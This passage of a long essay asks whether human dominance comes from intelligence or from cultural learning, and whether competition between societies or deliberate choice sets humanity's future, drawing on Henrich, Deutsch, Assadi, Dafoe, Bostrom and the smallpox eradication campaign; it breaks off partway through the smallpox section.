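In this model, the invention spreads like an infection. While it is rare, a sociable person who has it passes it on to about five others, so it soon reaches nearly everyone. A genius passes it on to half a person on average, so it soon stops spreading. The invention would also reach 99.9 per cent of geniuses if they had ten friends each, but only 0.2 per cent of sociable people if they had one. Cleverness hardly matters in the model once people are well connected. But the model gives both groups the same chance of learning from a friend, so it assumes that cleverness doesn't help anyone learn, which a defender of intelligence would deny.

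Some experimental evidence supports the mechanism. Researchers have set up chains of volunteers who make paper aeroplanes or baskets and pass on what they have learned, like successive generations. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such work, concludes that improvements are more likely to build up when people can teach or talk, and when groups are larger or only partly connected. Henrich agrees that a population can be too connected, but he thinks few populations were too connected for most of human history.

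### Manioc and cyanide

Manioc, also called cassava, is a South American root that can cause cyanide poisoning. According to Collins, groups that have eaten it for generations grate, scrape, separate, wash and boil it, and leave it to stand. Because the poisoning takes years to appear, a cook who skipped the waiting to test whether it was necessary would save time, see nobody fall ill, and have reason to think the step was pointless. If her family became ill years later, she could easily blame something else. A curious cook may therefore do worse than one who simply does what her mother did.

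The Portuguese carried manioc to West Africa but not the methods for preparing it, and people there have suffered cyanide poisoning for hundreds of years. Some African groups have developed their own methods, but these are spreading slowly.

The South American routine could have arisen without anyone understanding the chemistry. Households that happened to process the root more thoroughly would have been healthier, and their neighbours might have copied them. Somebody may also have noticed that processing the root prevented illness, and later generations forgot the reason. Henrich has better evidence for how such practices survive than for how they begin. For example, cooks in parts of the Americas add wood ash to corn meal, which releases niacin and so prevents the disease pellagra. When researchers asked the cooks why they did it, they said it was just their custom.

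*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses the manioc case and argues that a technique copied without understanding works only as long as conditions stay the same. Someone who has to use different materials, or adapt an old tool to a new task, often needs to know why the technique worked.

Experiments haven't settled how much understanding matters. Maxime Derex and colleagues asked chains of volunteers to adjust a wheel so that it rolled faster. The wheels got faster over successive "generations" of volunteers, but the volunteers' understanding of the physics didn't improve. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* notes that a second study with the same set-up found that understanding did help. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* adds that the volunteers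 had all learned some physics at school and could form ideas about how the wheel worked. They therefore had some knowledge to build on, though perhaps too little understanding to explain the improvement.

### Toddlers, apes and matching pennies

If humans are generally more intelligent than apes, young children should beat apes at most mental tasks, but if the human advantage is in learning from others, children should do better mainly on social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk but were years away from school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward and comparing quantities, while the social tasks included following someone's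 gaze, reading intentions and copying a solution.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The primatologists de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that the test was unfair to the apes. The children had a tester of their own species, a parent beside them and spoken instructions, whereas the apes faced a human alone and in confinement. These differences matter most for social tasks, so they could have created the gap that the study found. Herrmann and colleagues replied that the children were shyer than the apes, and that the only study to compare human and ape demonstrators had found no difference. They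 also interpreted the low copying score as showing that apes do learn from others but often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, whereas children tend to follow the exact method. That is enough for Henrich's theory, which needs people who copy faithfully.

The physical tasks leave more room for doubt. Children did better than chimpanzees at working out a hidden cause, such as which shaken cup contained the reward (85 per cent against 61), and Herrmann and colleagues concede that the distinctive human ability may be understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's minds. The tests may also be too coarse. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and found that they did about as well as apes. If the tests barely distinguish between baboons and chimpanzees,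 a tie between chimpanzees and children is weaker evidence that their abilities are equal. The children were also only two and a half, so some of what adults can do may come from later brain development rather than from what others teach them.

Chimpanzees do better than adult humans at some tasks. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014) had pairs of chimpanzees play versions of matching pennies. Each player touches a left or right button. The Matcher wins if the choices match, and the Mismatcher wins if they differ. A predictable player loses, so both should mix their choices. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixtures at which neither player can gain by changing their own.

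For instance, suppose the Matcher gets 3 for a match on the left and 1 for a match on the right. If the Mismatcher goes right with probability *q*, the Matcher can expect 3(1 − *q*) from going left and *q* from going right. The two are equal when *q* = 3/4. At any other value, the Matcher does better on one side, and the Mismatcher could exploit that preference. So the Mismatcher should go right three times out of four even though the lopsided rewards are the Matcher's, a result few people find obvious.

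In the two games with uneven rewards, the theory predicted that Mismatchers would go right 75 and 80 per cent of the time, and the chimpanzees did so 73 and 79 per cent. Human volunteers played only the 80 per cent game. Across both roles, they missed the predictions by 13.5 percentage points on average, while the chimpanzees missed by 2. The comparison is imperfect because the chimpanzees had used touch screens before and were playing against their own mother or child, but the gap remained when Martin and colleagues counted only each species' first 400 rounds. They suggest that chimpanzees, who compete constantly, have kept a skill that humans partly lost as their brains made room for language. The skill is narrow, and the rules stopped the humans from talking, but the result is still evidence against the idea that humans are better at every kind of thinking.

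### Copying takes intelligence too

The apes that Herrmann and colleagues tested had grown up in close contact with humans, surrounded by human tools and habits, yet nobody would expect them to take up farming or learn to read. Strain's men had human minds but lacked the right culture, so dominance seems to require both a human mind and the right culture. The best defence of the premise about intelligence is probably that something in human minds lets people absorb a culture, and it seems reasonable to call that a kind of intelligence.

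Reasoning also helps people copy. In the basket-making experiment in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, volunteers seem to have relied on reasoning about cause and effect to plan and improve their baskets. A person who finds an abandoned tool can sometimes work out its purpose from its shape, and then how someone made it. This gets harder as tools become more complicated, so it may have mattered most early in human culture.

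Collins reports that people in small-scale societies may have a vocabulary of 3,000 to 5,000 words, while a typical American 17-year-old knows 40,000 to 60,000. He notes that if brains grew to store the available culture, it isn't clear why they had room for ten times as many words. Perhaps a general-purpose intelligence came first and left spare capacity, or perhaps culture supplied tools, such as writing, that let the same brain hold more.

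The philosopher Ellen Clarke and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes like Henrich's general picture but think he never says exactly what cultural learning is. He suggests that cultural learners actively seek information from others, but in *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016), they point out that young rats do this too. Before its first solid meal, a rat looks for an adult that is feeding and eats the same food. Other animals also prefer to copy the old, the successful or the majority, and simple attention may explain most of these preferences, since a successful animal is usually next to the food. Working out what other people want and believe is more likely to be distinctively human. But it fits awkwardly with Henrich's theory, because a learner who asks what an expert is trying to achieve isn't copying blindly.

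Clarke and Heyes are also puzzled that Henrich treats the abilities behind cultural learning as genetic adaptations. If culture can produce canoes and religions, it might also produce ways of thinking, which Clarke and Heyes call "cognitive gadgets", and children would learn these from the people around them. If they are right, some of the intelligence that supposedly explains human culture is a product of culture, and a society could in principle lose it without genetic change.

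Other animals complicate the claim that humans are unique. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024) describes bees doing something that many researchers had thought only humans could do. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (2025) reports that bighorn sheep that people moved to new land did not migrate at first, but over generations they migrated further and became better at reaching fresh grass. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) conclude that human culture is unique because it has no obvious limit on what it can come to include, not because it accumulates or is copied accurately. Intelligence can still explain human dominance, but the explanation then depends on how far human culture can go.

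### Deutsch's argument

The physicist David Deutsch gives exceptionalists a stronger argument than individual cleverness. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he accepts that humans are helpless without knowledge, and notes that a winter night in Oxford could kill anyone who lacked clothing and other technology. His claim is about what people can eventually do because they can create explanations. He argues that any mind with this ability can in principle understand anything that can be explained, since people can use paper and computers to overcome their limited memory and speed.

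Deutsch then argues that this makes people's reach almost unlimited. With the right knowledge, he says, people could bring about any physical change that the laws of nature don't forbid, such as deflecting an asteroid. His reason is that if the laws allowed a change that no amount of knowledge could bring about, its impossibility would itself be a testable regularity in nature, and so a law of nature. This argument is neat but perhaps too quick, because a change could also be out of reach for reasons that aren't laws, such as having too little time before the asteroid arrives.

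Deutsch and Henrich disagree less about the distant past than one might expect. Deutsch thinks that people in traditional societies used their creativity mainly to keep customs the same. Even faithful copying takes creativity, because watching someone's movements doesn't reveal the idea behind them, and the copier has to guess it.

Henrich and Deutsch differ more over where technology comes from. Henrich points out that people learned about thermodynamics from early steam engines, rather than using thermodynamics to invent them. The atomic bomb better supports Deutsch's emphasis on explanation. Physicists worked out on paper that a nuclear chain reaction was possible before anyone had produced one, and no society could have developed the bomb by copying small improvements from its neighbours. Human power seems to have depended more on blind accumulation 50,000 years ago and to depend more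 on explanation today.

### From achievable to chosen

Even if Deutsch is right that a good future is achievable with the right knowledge, people may not choose it or may fail to get it. No law of nature prevented vaccination in 1520, when smallpox killed a large share of the people of central Mexico, but Edward Jenner's vaccine was more than 270 years away. The laws of nature also permit human extinction, and people may now know enough to cause it. So Deutsch's argument gives no reason to think a good future is more likely than a terrible one.

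People can also fail to use knowledge they have. The crews in the fishery example understood why the fish were disappearing. Deutsch could reply that they lacked a different kind of knowledge: how to design rules that all ten would accept and keep. He may well be right, but if every failure counts as missing knowledge, "the right knowledge" has to include knowing how to get billions of people to agree, and the argument gives no reason to expect anyone to find this out in time.

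Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, holds that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could describe a future discovery in detail would already have made it. The creativity that makes humans powerful therefore also makes their future hard to foresee, and foresight was one of Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's conditions for control. Deutsch would answer that people don't need a forecast if they can notice and correct their mistakes. This works well for mistakes that people survive, but Ord argues that existential risks call for foresight instead of trial and error, because they leave no second chance.

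### Dominance without foresight

If useful practices can spread among people who don't know why they work, a species can become dominant without planning to. Ord writes that long before farming, people with boats, clothing and fire had travelled further than any mammal before them. Presumably none of them set out to settle the planet, but moved to the next valley or island, as their descendants did after them. Foresight has since improved in some areas, and the eradication of smallpox was planned. But humanity's overall power is poor evidence of foresight, because much of that power could have grown without it.

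In a passage that Collins quotes, Henrich writes that humans are bad at designing effective institutions on purpose, and that until they improve they should let alternative institutions compete and "dump the losers, keep the winners". Such competition could still count as control under Assadi's test, like a market that people set up on purpose.

When whole societies compete, nobody decides what counts as winning, and customs that help a society grow or defeat its neighbours can spread even if its members would rather live without them. A custom can also last without being useful. Henrich notes that the rewards and punishments that keep people cooperating have also sustained footbinding and the eating of dead relatives, which spreads a fatal brain disease.

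## The argument that competition, not choice, sets the direction

Guive Assadi and several other writers think that competition between societies explains some of the largest changes in history, and that it may explain the future too. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some practices, such as growing crops or making guns, give the groups that adopt them an advantage in numbers, wealth or fighting strength.
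2. Groups without such a practice either copy it or lose land and people to the groups that have it.
3. Nobody can stop this from happening everywhere.
4. In the long run, therefore, the practices that become common are the ones that give an advantage, whatever people would have preferred.

People make many choices in this account. One village decides to plant wheat and its neighbour refuses. But if the village that refuses ends up with less land and fewer descendants, then a thousand years later most people in the valley will be living on wheat. Nobody has to understand the process. A group can gain from a practice it took up for religious reasons or by accident, whereas each crew in the fishery example worked out that going to sea paid better than staying in port.

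### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose that 1 per cent of people have some practice, and that their numbers grow 0.1 per cent a year faster than everyone else's. For every thousand people with the practice, that means one extra person a year, which nobody would notice. For the practice to reach 99 per cent, the ratio of people with it to people without it has to go from 1:99 to 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase. If *s* is the yearly growth advantage, the time this takes is

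*t* = ln(9,801) ÷ *s* ≈ 9.19 ÷ *s*

With an advantage of 0.1 per cent, the answer is about 9,200 years, less time than has passed since farming began. With an advantage of 1 per cent, it is about 920 years.

The formula can be extended to include what people want. Suppose that each year a fraction *d* of the people with the practice give it up because they dislike it. Their share of the population then settles at 1 − *d*/*s*, or falls to zero if *d* is bigger than *s*. If the advantage is 1 per cent and 0.2 per cent of those with the practice quit each year, it still reaches 80 per cent of the population. If the advantage is only 0.1 per cent, the same rate of quitting eliminates the practice. So even under pure competition, people's preferences can eliminate a practice with a small advantage, though this is much harder when the advantage is large.

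This crude model assumes that the advantage stays the same for thousands of years and leaves out copying and conquest, which could make a practice spread much faster.

### Why farming won

Assadi's main historical example is the rise of farming. People domesticated plants or animals independently in at least eleven regions, according to *Let's go fishing* (2021), a study of how small-scale societies get their food. The earliest domestic cereals are 11,000 to 12,000 years old. In northern China, two kinds of millet were adapting to cultivation by 6,500 years ago. *Unravelling domestication* (2025) notes that farming and herding began in tropical forests, deserts and high mountains, and that no single cause can explain every case.

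Farming began separately in so many places that it probably wasn't a fluke, but that doesn't show that competition made it spread. People might simply have liked it, which is why the health of early farmers matters so much to the argument.

People's health seems to have got worse, on average, after they took up farming. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (2020) cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses of populations in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. The likely reasons, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2021), are a greater risk of famine, a narrower range of nutrients, and more infectious disease in settled villages. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016), a study of 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe, describes stunted growth followed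 by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

In some places, however, height stayed about the same or even rose, and some of the more complicated cases involve wet-rice farming. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) describes a mix of changes, with foragers and farmers in many regions differing less than older studies suggested. Skeletons are also hard to interpret. An illness marks a bone only if the person survives long enough for the mark to form, so people in a population with fewer marks may just have died sooner after falling ill.

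Farmers could take over most of the world despite being less healthy than foragers, partly because they had children more often. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* points out that a settled life shortens the gap between births. In an invented example, a foraging woman has a child every four years for twenty years, and 40 per cent of the children die young, so three of her five children survive. A farming woman has a child every three years over the same period and half of them die, but she still has about 3.3 surviving children on average. With generations of 25 years, the farmers' growth advantage is roughly 0.4 per cent a year, enough to take them from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 2,200 years.

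Farming also gets more food from the same land than foraging. According to Assadi, farmers therefore tended to win when their growing populations brought them into conflict with foragers, who had to move, die or start farming. Ancient DNA supports this for much of Europe, where early farmers descended mostly from Anatolian migrants. In central Anatolia, however, local foragers seem to have taken up farming without newcomers replacing them.

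The geographer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. Stone Age people had no way to decide together across continents, and if they could have, most would probably not have voted to end foraging.

### Did people try farming and drop it?

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow give a very different account in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They argue that farming could be reversed, and that many people who knew how to farm decided against it. Overland's *Playing with history* explains their idea of "play farming", in which people experimented with growing crops alongside an established way of life. Other groups farmed for centuries and then went back to foraging or herding. Graeber and Wengrow cite, for example, Britain around 3300 BC, where people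 largely gave up cereals and returned to gathering hazelnuts but kept their pigs and cattle.

A review in Not Even Past says that Graeber and Wengrow have only a "very limited basis" for thinking people periodically abandoned farming to protect their leisure and freedom. *Resetting History's Dial?* (Scheidel 2022) argues that they give too much weight to ideas as a cause of change, and so can't explain the broad direction of human development.

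Current archaeology fits Graeber and Wengrow's picture of the early stages fairly well. *Let's go fishing* reports that the transition to farming was generally slow and depended on local conditions, and people were growing wild cereals long before domestic ones existed. If farming had only a small advantage at first, a modest number of people giving it up each year could have kept it from spreading. The British may have been among them, though they could have given up wheat because of a run of bad harvests just as easily as out of a love of freedom.

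Graeber and Wengrow have more trouble explaining why the reversals didn't last. Cereals returned to Britain in the Bronze Age, and today hardly anyone lives by foraging alone. If each society had been free to choose, we would expect more of a mixture by now. Perhaps societies had a good deal of choice at first, but the advantage of farming grew as farming populations became denser, until people on good land could no longer realistically refuse to farm. That seems more likely than nearly everyone coming to prefer farming, although people might well accept being a few centimetres shorter in return for a full granary or a bigger family.

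### Murphy's raft and Hanson's train

Tom Murphy, a retired physicist, applies the same reasoning to almost every development since fire. In Resilience's *The ride of our lives* (2022), he borrows the writer Daniel Schmachtenberger's term "obligate" for superior technology, meaning that groups have to use it or be outcompeted. A tribe with fire could cook food that others couldn't eat, stay warm, drive out game and burn its enemies' land. Murphy thinks the same is true of farming, science, fossil fuels, capitalism and democracy. He compares humanity to people on a raft who reach a larger river and "decide" to go downstream.

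Murphy expects competition to end in ecological collapse. Selection favours short-term advantage, so a practice can win and still ruin everyone who uses it. For example, a kingdom that cuts down its forests to smelt iron might conquer a neighbour that looks after its trees, and then run out of fuel. By then, the neighbour's more careful customs would be gone too.

The argument is much more convincing for fire than for democracy, since many powerful states still aren't democratic. Murphy's version is also hard to test. If a society refuses a technology and disappears, that supports the theory, but if the society survives, Murphy could say that the technology wasn't superior after all. He doesn't think the situation is hopeless, and ends by suggesting that people might learn to steer even though they never have before, which would make the third premise a fact about the past and not a law.

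The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion by a different route in *No One Rules The World*. He had given 79 talks about his book on a future economy run by software copies of human brains, and listeners kept asking how such a future could come about if most people didn't want it. He thinks they were picturing social outcomes as a weighted average of what individuals want. When he asked what would prevent an unpopular future, the most common answer was a revolution, but revolutions are rare and often fail, and the present world has many features that majorities dislike. Hanson suggests that people hold the distant future to a different standard because they know so few details about it that the choices look simple.

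On technology, Hanson writes that "no one has been driving the tech train". New inventions have mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted them enough. This is plausible because even if each of 200 countries independently had only a 2 per cent chance of allowing a new technology, there would be a 98 per cent chance that at least one would allow it.

Hanson's point explains why unpopular technologies appear, but not why they spread. A technique that is legal in one small country might never matter to anyone else. For his point to show that competition sets the direction, the country that allows the technology must gain something from it that forces other countries to follow.

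### Dafoe and the scale of history

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, tried to supply this missing step in his doctoral research on technological determinism, the family of views on which technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. He describes the research in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Critics of determinism often say that technology only opens a door, and Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through". Once one group uses a technology to gain an advantage, the others come under pressure to adopt it or lose their resources. He calls this theory military-economic adaptationism.

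Scholars of technology had largely given up on such theories. Some mid-twentieth-century writers, such as Jacques Ellul, had treated technology almost as a being with a will of its own. Later historians and sociologists studied how particular machines were developed. They found people with rival interests and many dead ends, but no technology that directed its own development. They concluded that people decide what form technology takes.

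Dafoe thinks the two sides were mostly looking at different scales. The closer scholars get to daily life, the more choice they tend to find, while those who compare centuries tend to find patterns that no one seems able to change. He imagines scientists who explain waves by wind and falling rocks. They would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who had noticed all over the world that the water rises when the moon is overhead, even if she couldn't yet say why. Similarly, most societies aren't fighting for survival in most years, so a study of one decade may miss the pressure of war that is obvious over five centuries.

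Dafoe describes selection at several levels. An inventor can build whatever she likes, but she needs money for it to spread, so it has to survive economic competition. The society that adopts it has to survive its neighbours, and the whole civilisation has to live within its environment. Murphy's waterfall would belong at this last level. People also anticipate these pressures. An aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes, and a government can likewise buy a weapon because it has imagined losing a war without it. Including anticipation makes the theory more realistic but harder to check, because a government that fears its rivals and one that simply wants military glory may buy the same weapon.

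Dafoe's best case is Japan. The Tokugawa government, which took power in 1603, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and, as Dafoe tells it, paid them not to make guns until the skill was lost. Historians doubt that the policy went so far, since lords kept guns in their armouries and villagers used them to protect crops from animals. But Japan fell far behind Europe in weapons over the next two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and handed out white flags so that the Japanese could signal when they wanted the bombardment to stop. He promised to return with more ships. Within fifteen years a revolution had brought in a government determined to learn everything it could from the West.

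The case shows competition ending a choice, but only after several generations of Japanese people had lived in the society their rulers chose. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, points out that the sea protected them, and that a people on the open steppes of Asia would have had far less freedom. Dafoe himself says few cases are so clear-cut. His other main example, taken from the historian Thomas Hughes, is British electricity, which small local power stations supplied until the cost became too high. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament had set up the body that built the national grid in peacetime, in 1926, so ordinary economics may explain the change better than war does.

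Milner and Solstad test the wider idea more systematically in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that countries adopt foreign technology partly to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that the strength of this pressure depends on the structure of the international system. If so, the pressure can fall as well as rise. Dafoe agrees that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he notes that claims about national security still strongly influence domestic politics.

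### From what is possible to what people use

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a more general claim that, as long as research doesn't effectively stop, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Governments can change the order in which technologies arrive by funding one field and neglecting another. But progress elsewhere will eventually make the neglected technology so easy to develop that even a tiny effort is enough.

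Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false. A capability might be too difficult for any amount of research to reach, or people might go on doing research forever and never happen to take the one route that leads to it. Even if the conjecture is true, he says, humanity could obtain a terrible capability and not use it. The competition argument makes such restraint seem much less likely, because if using a capability gives an advantage, one group's use puts the others under pressure to use it too.

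*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two possible outcomes of this competition. In the "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario, people can scan a brain in enough detail to run the mind as software, and these uploaded minds can copy themselves. To save effort, they hire specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then to put their thoughts into words, and finally to make decisions about their personal lives. Minds that insist on doing everything themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, are less efficient and gradually lose out. The result could be an enormously productive society with nobody conscious in it. In the "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, the workers are still conscious, but love, jokes, art and games have disappeared because non-stop drudgery produces more.

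Bostrom suggests that jokes and dancing evolved partly as signals of health or status that were hard to fake, like a peacock's tail. Future minds might have more efficient ways to prove their qualities, just as lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches. Jokes and dancing therefore might not survive future competition, even though evolution produced them.

Nothing like this has happened yet, and Bostrom thinks that's because human desires have not adapted to modern conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but very few men want that. Human reproduction is also slow, but minds running as software would not have that limit. If one type of uploaded mind doubled in number every week while the others stayed constant, it would go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in a little over 13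 weeks.

In Bostrom's view, this could be a disaster even if the losers survived. Minds that enjoy their lives might remain as numerous as before but have only a tiny share of the world's resources, while their competitors used up the rest.

Bostrom sees no strong reason to believe or doubt that evolution will lead to either scenario by default. He argues that if it will, only a singleton could prevent it. A single country that taxed outsourcing and subsidised fuller lives would fall behind countries that didn't, so selection would continue between countries instead of within them. The singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a permanent alliance, or even a moral code that people everywhere accepted and enforced. Bostrom treats whether anyone should try to create one as a separate question.

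### Assadi's three ways out

Assadi allows that three conditions might prevent an evolutionary future, in which competition sets a course that almost no one wanted. One is a world government, which could forbid an advantageous practice everywhere. States might form one voluntarily, or one state might grow strong enough to conquer the rest. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain went from about 1 per cent of the world economy to about 15. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country such as China or the United States from 15 per cent to perhaps 95. If the country outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did, it would reach only about 75 per cent, but that might well be enough to conquer the rest.

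A world government would also have to last. One that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a small fraction of the time life on Earth has left.

Strong multilateral coordination is another possibility. Assadi cites Alanya in Turkey, where fishers in the 1970s were in much the same position as the ten boats in the fishery example. They limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. Each boat drew a starting spot by lot and moved along by one every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. States have sometimes managed something similar, as when they agreed to protect the ozone layer.

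States find it harder than fishers do, partly because they have more to hide. The United States might be unable to prove that its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack without helping an enemy to find them. Assadi discusses possible remedies, such as making countries deposit money that they lose if they break a treaty, or having rivals jointly build machines to enforce one. But the second idea requires each side to trust the other's engineers. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write warhead-inspection software that looked honest but could be made to cheat. The winning program could pass off an object with a tiny amount of fissile material as a real warhead. New technology may therefore help liars as much as it helps people who want to keep their word.

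The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a group ignore its competitors without losing its land or independence. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean may have had one, because no farming society could reach them until ships improved. The sea also protected Tokugawa Japan, though less well. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach, which would protect societies in one from those in another. But a group with unusual values would have to compete successfully until then, and the competition might change its values.

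### A lower bound

Assadi argues that if an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, then its probability can't be lower than the probability that they are all absent:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, if there is no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, if there is neither)

Suppose someone thinks these probabilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. The bound is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21. This assumes that humanity survives long enough for competition to have its full effect. If there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct first, the bound falls to 0.21 × 0.9 ≈ 0.19.

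The "if" in each term matters because the rivalries that prevent a world government would probably make treaties harder as well. Someone who thinks strong coordination is fairly likely in general might therefore think it much less likely in a world that had failed to unite. Raising the second number from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise the bound, before the adjustment for extinction, from 21 to about 34 per cent.

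Assadi uses the formula to show how confident someone has to be to dismiss the possibility, and doesn't argue for particular numbers. To get the bound below 1 per cent, a person would need to be about 78 per cent sure of each safeguard, even if the ones before it had failed, or 99 per cent sure of a single one. That seems like a lot of confidence about the far future.

It is a lower bound because having one of the conditions doesn't guarantee a chosen future. A world government, for example, might leave competition alone. But the bound holds only if an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent, and Assadi is not entirely consistent about this. He says in one place that it is difficult to see how else such a future could be prevented, and in another that it would not be possible to avoid it.

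There are at least three ways in which the assumption could fail:

- Competition might happen to lead somewhere that people would have chosen anyway.
- The future might depend mostly on accidents and side effects. Dafoe mentions Langdon Winner's picture of societies adrift on a "sea of unintended consequences". Nobody would have chosen such a future, but competition wouldn't have selected it either.
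- Competition might be too weak, or its demands might change too often, to push the world far in any one direction. A patchwork of partial treaties and fairly good defences might be enough to keep it weak, even if none of them counted as strong.

Someone who thought an evolutionary future was 80 per cent likely if none of the three conditions held would also have to multiply by 0.8. In the example, this lowers 21 per cent to about 17, and 19 per cent to about 15. So the argument still works if there is some doubt about its main assumption, but its estimate then depends on one more guess.

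### Practices that survive at a cost

The best evidence against the assumption is that people today keep up many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, even though there is no world government and states coordinate strongly on only a few matters. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though it is generally safer. By his reckoning, these countries are giving up energy and suffering the illnesses that pollution causes. He also concedes that some political constitutions and many features of the world religions have lasted for centuries without obviously being the most competitive options.

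Some of these examples are stronger than others. A weekly day of rest takes up to a seventh of a society's working time, but a religion that requires one might make up for the loss by encouraging trust or large families. Most countries with laws on cloning human beings forbid it, but it is easy to decline because a cloned baby would give a state no military or economic advantage for decades, if ever. Refusing guns, as Japan partly did, was a much harder test.

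*No True Scotland*, an essay on the history of technology, adds examples from earlier societies. Cahokia, a Native American city near present-day St Louis, became the centre of a complex and dominant society without writing. The raiders known as the Sea Peoples helped bring down some Bronze Age states that had more elaborate technology. Other peoples without central bureaucracies prospered beside empires and sometimes outlasted them. The essay warns of survivorship bias in stories about competition, since anyone who looks only at the winners can easily conclude that whatever the winners had was necessary.

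*No True Scotland* also grants that farming states tended to outcompete their pastoral neighbours through much of early history, so these cases don't refute the competition argument. But they suggest there may have been several ways to stay competitive at any given time. If so, Murphy's river had more than one channel, and people could have had a real choice between them even though they couldn't turn back.

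Assadi answers that societies may face unusually little pressure at present, because most people are much richer than they need to be to survive and their societies can afford expensive habits. But if there is a limit to the wealth people can get from a fixed stock of resources, incomes will eventually stop rising, and population growth could then bring them back down to subsistence. People struggling to survive can spare little for customs that reduce their food supply.

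The other reason is the speed of technological change. Even a practice with an advantage of 1 per cent a year needs about nine centuries to become dominant by growth alone, and James Watt improved the steam engine only about 250 years ago. Technology keeps changing which practices are advantageous before selection can make them dominant. If technology ever stops advancing, the same practices might stay advantageous for thousands of years, which would give selection enough time.

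The point about speed seems hard to dispute, as long as technology does slow down. The point about wealth is less certain, because birth rates have fallen in most of the world as people have become richer. Bostrom would reply that some groups still have large families and will make up a growing share of the population. He cites the Hutterites, a religious community in North America whose women averaged nine children each in the mid-twentieth century. A group that grew 3 per cent a year faster than its neighbours could go from 1 per cent of the population to half of it in about 150 years. But Hutterite families have become much smaller since then, and the children of strict communities sometimes leave. If enough of them leave, the group never takes over, for the same reason that a practice with a small advantage can die out when people are free to give it up.

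## Deliberate attempts to change the course of history

People have sometimes set out to change the direction of history, and Ord thinks they can do so again to address the greatest risks to humanity. He reasons that these risks come from human action, so human action can address them, which is why he calls survival a choice.

It helps when a danger has a human cause. Nobody knows how to stop a supervolcano from erupting, but people could end the risk of nuclear war by dismantling the world's 12,000 or so warheads, which would take no new science. However, what people could do if they all acted together may not be something humanity can choose. People can cause something without controlling it, as they do with antibiotic resistance. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi says that a collective action problem prevents nuclear disarmament, and that one could argue the same about pandemics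 and climate change.

People can also control some dangers they did not cause. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. Assadi notes that a failure to prepare for asteroids might still come from a collective action problem, because every country benefits from protection whoever pays for it. People's ability to organise the remedy therefore matters most.

Ord's conclusion would follow with the added premise that the people whose actions create a risk can agree to act differently, keep to that agreement, and know enough about the long-run consequences to pick an alternative that works. Ord would probably accept this. He writes that existential risks demand more coordination across countries and generations than people have ever achieved, and that humanity lacks the foresight it needs. On this reading, humanity is not yet able to choose survival, and earlier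 attempts to change the course of history give some idea of how far it has to go.

### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Jenner's vaccine dates from 1796, and by the 1950s Europe and North America had eliminated the disease, but it was still common in much of Asia, Africa and South America. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate it worldwide. Member states agreed the next year but provided very little money. In 1966 they approved a larger budget of about $2.4 million a year, by a margin of two votes. The intensified campaign began in January 1967, when at least 10 million people were catching smallpox every year, and aimed to eradicate the disease within ten years.

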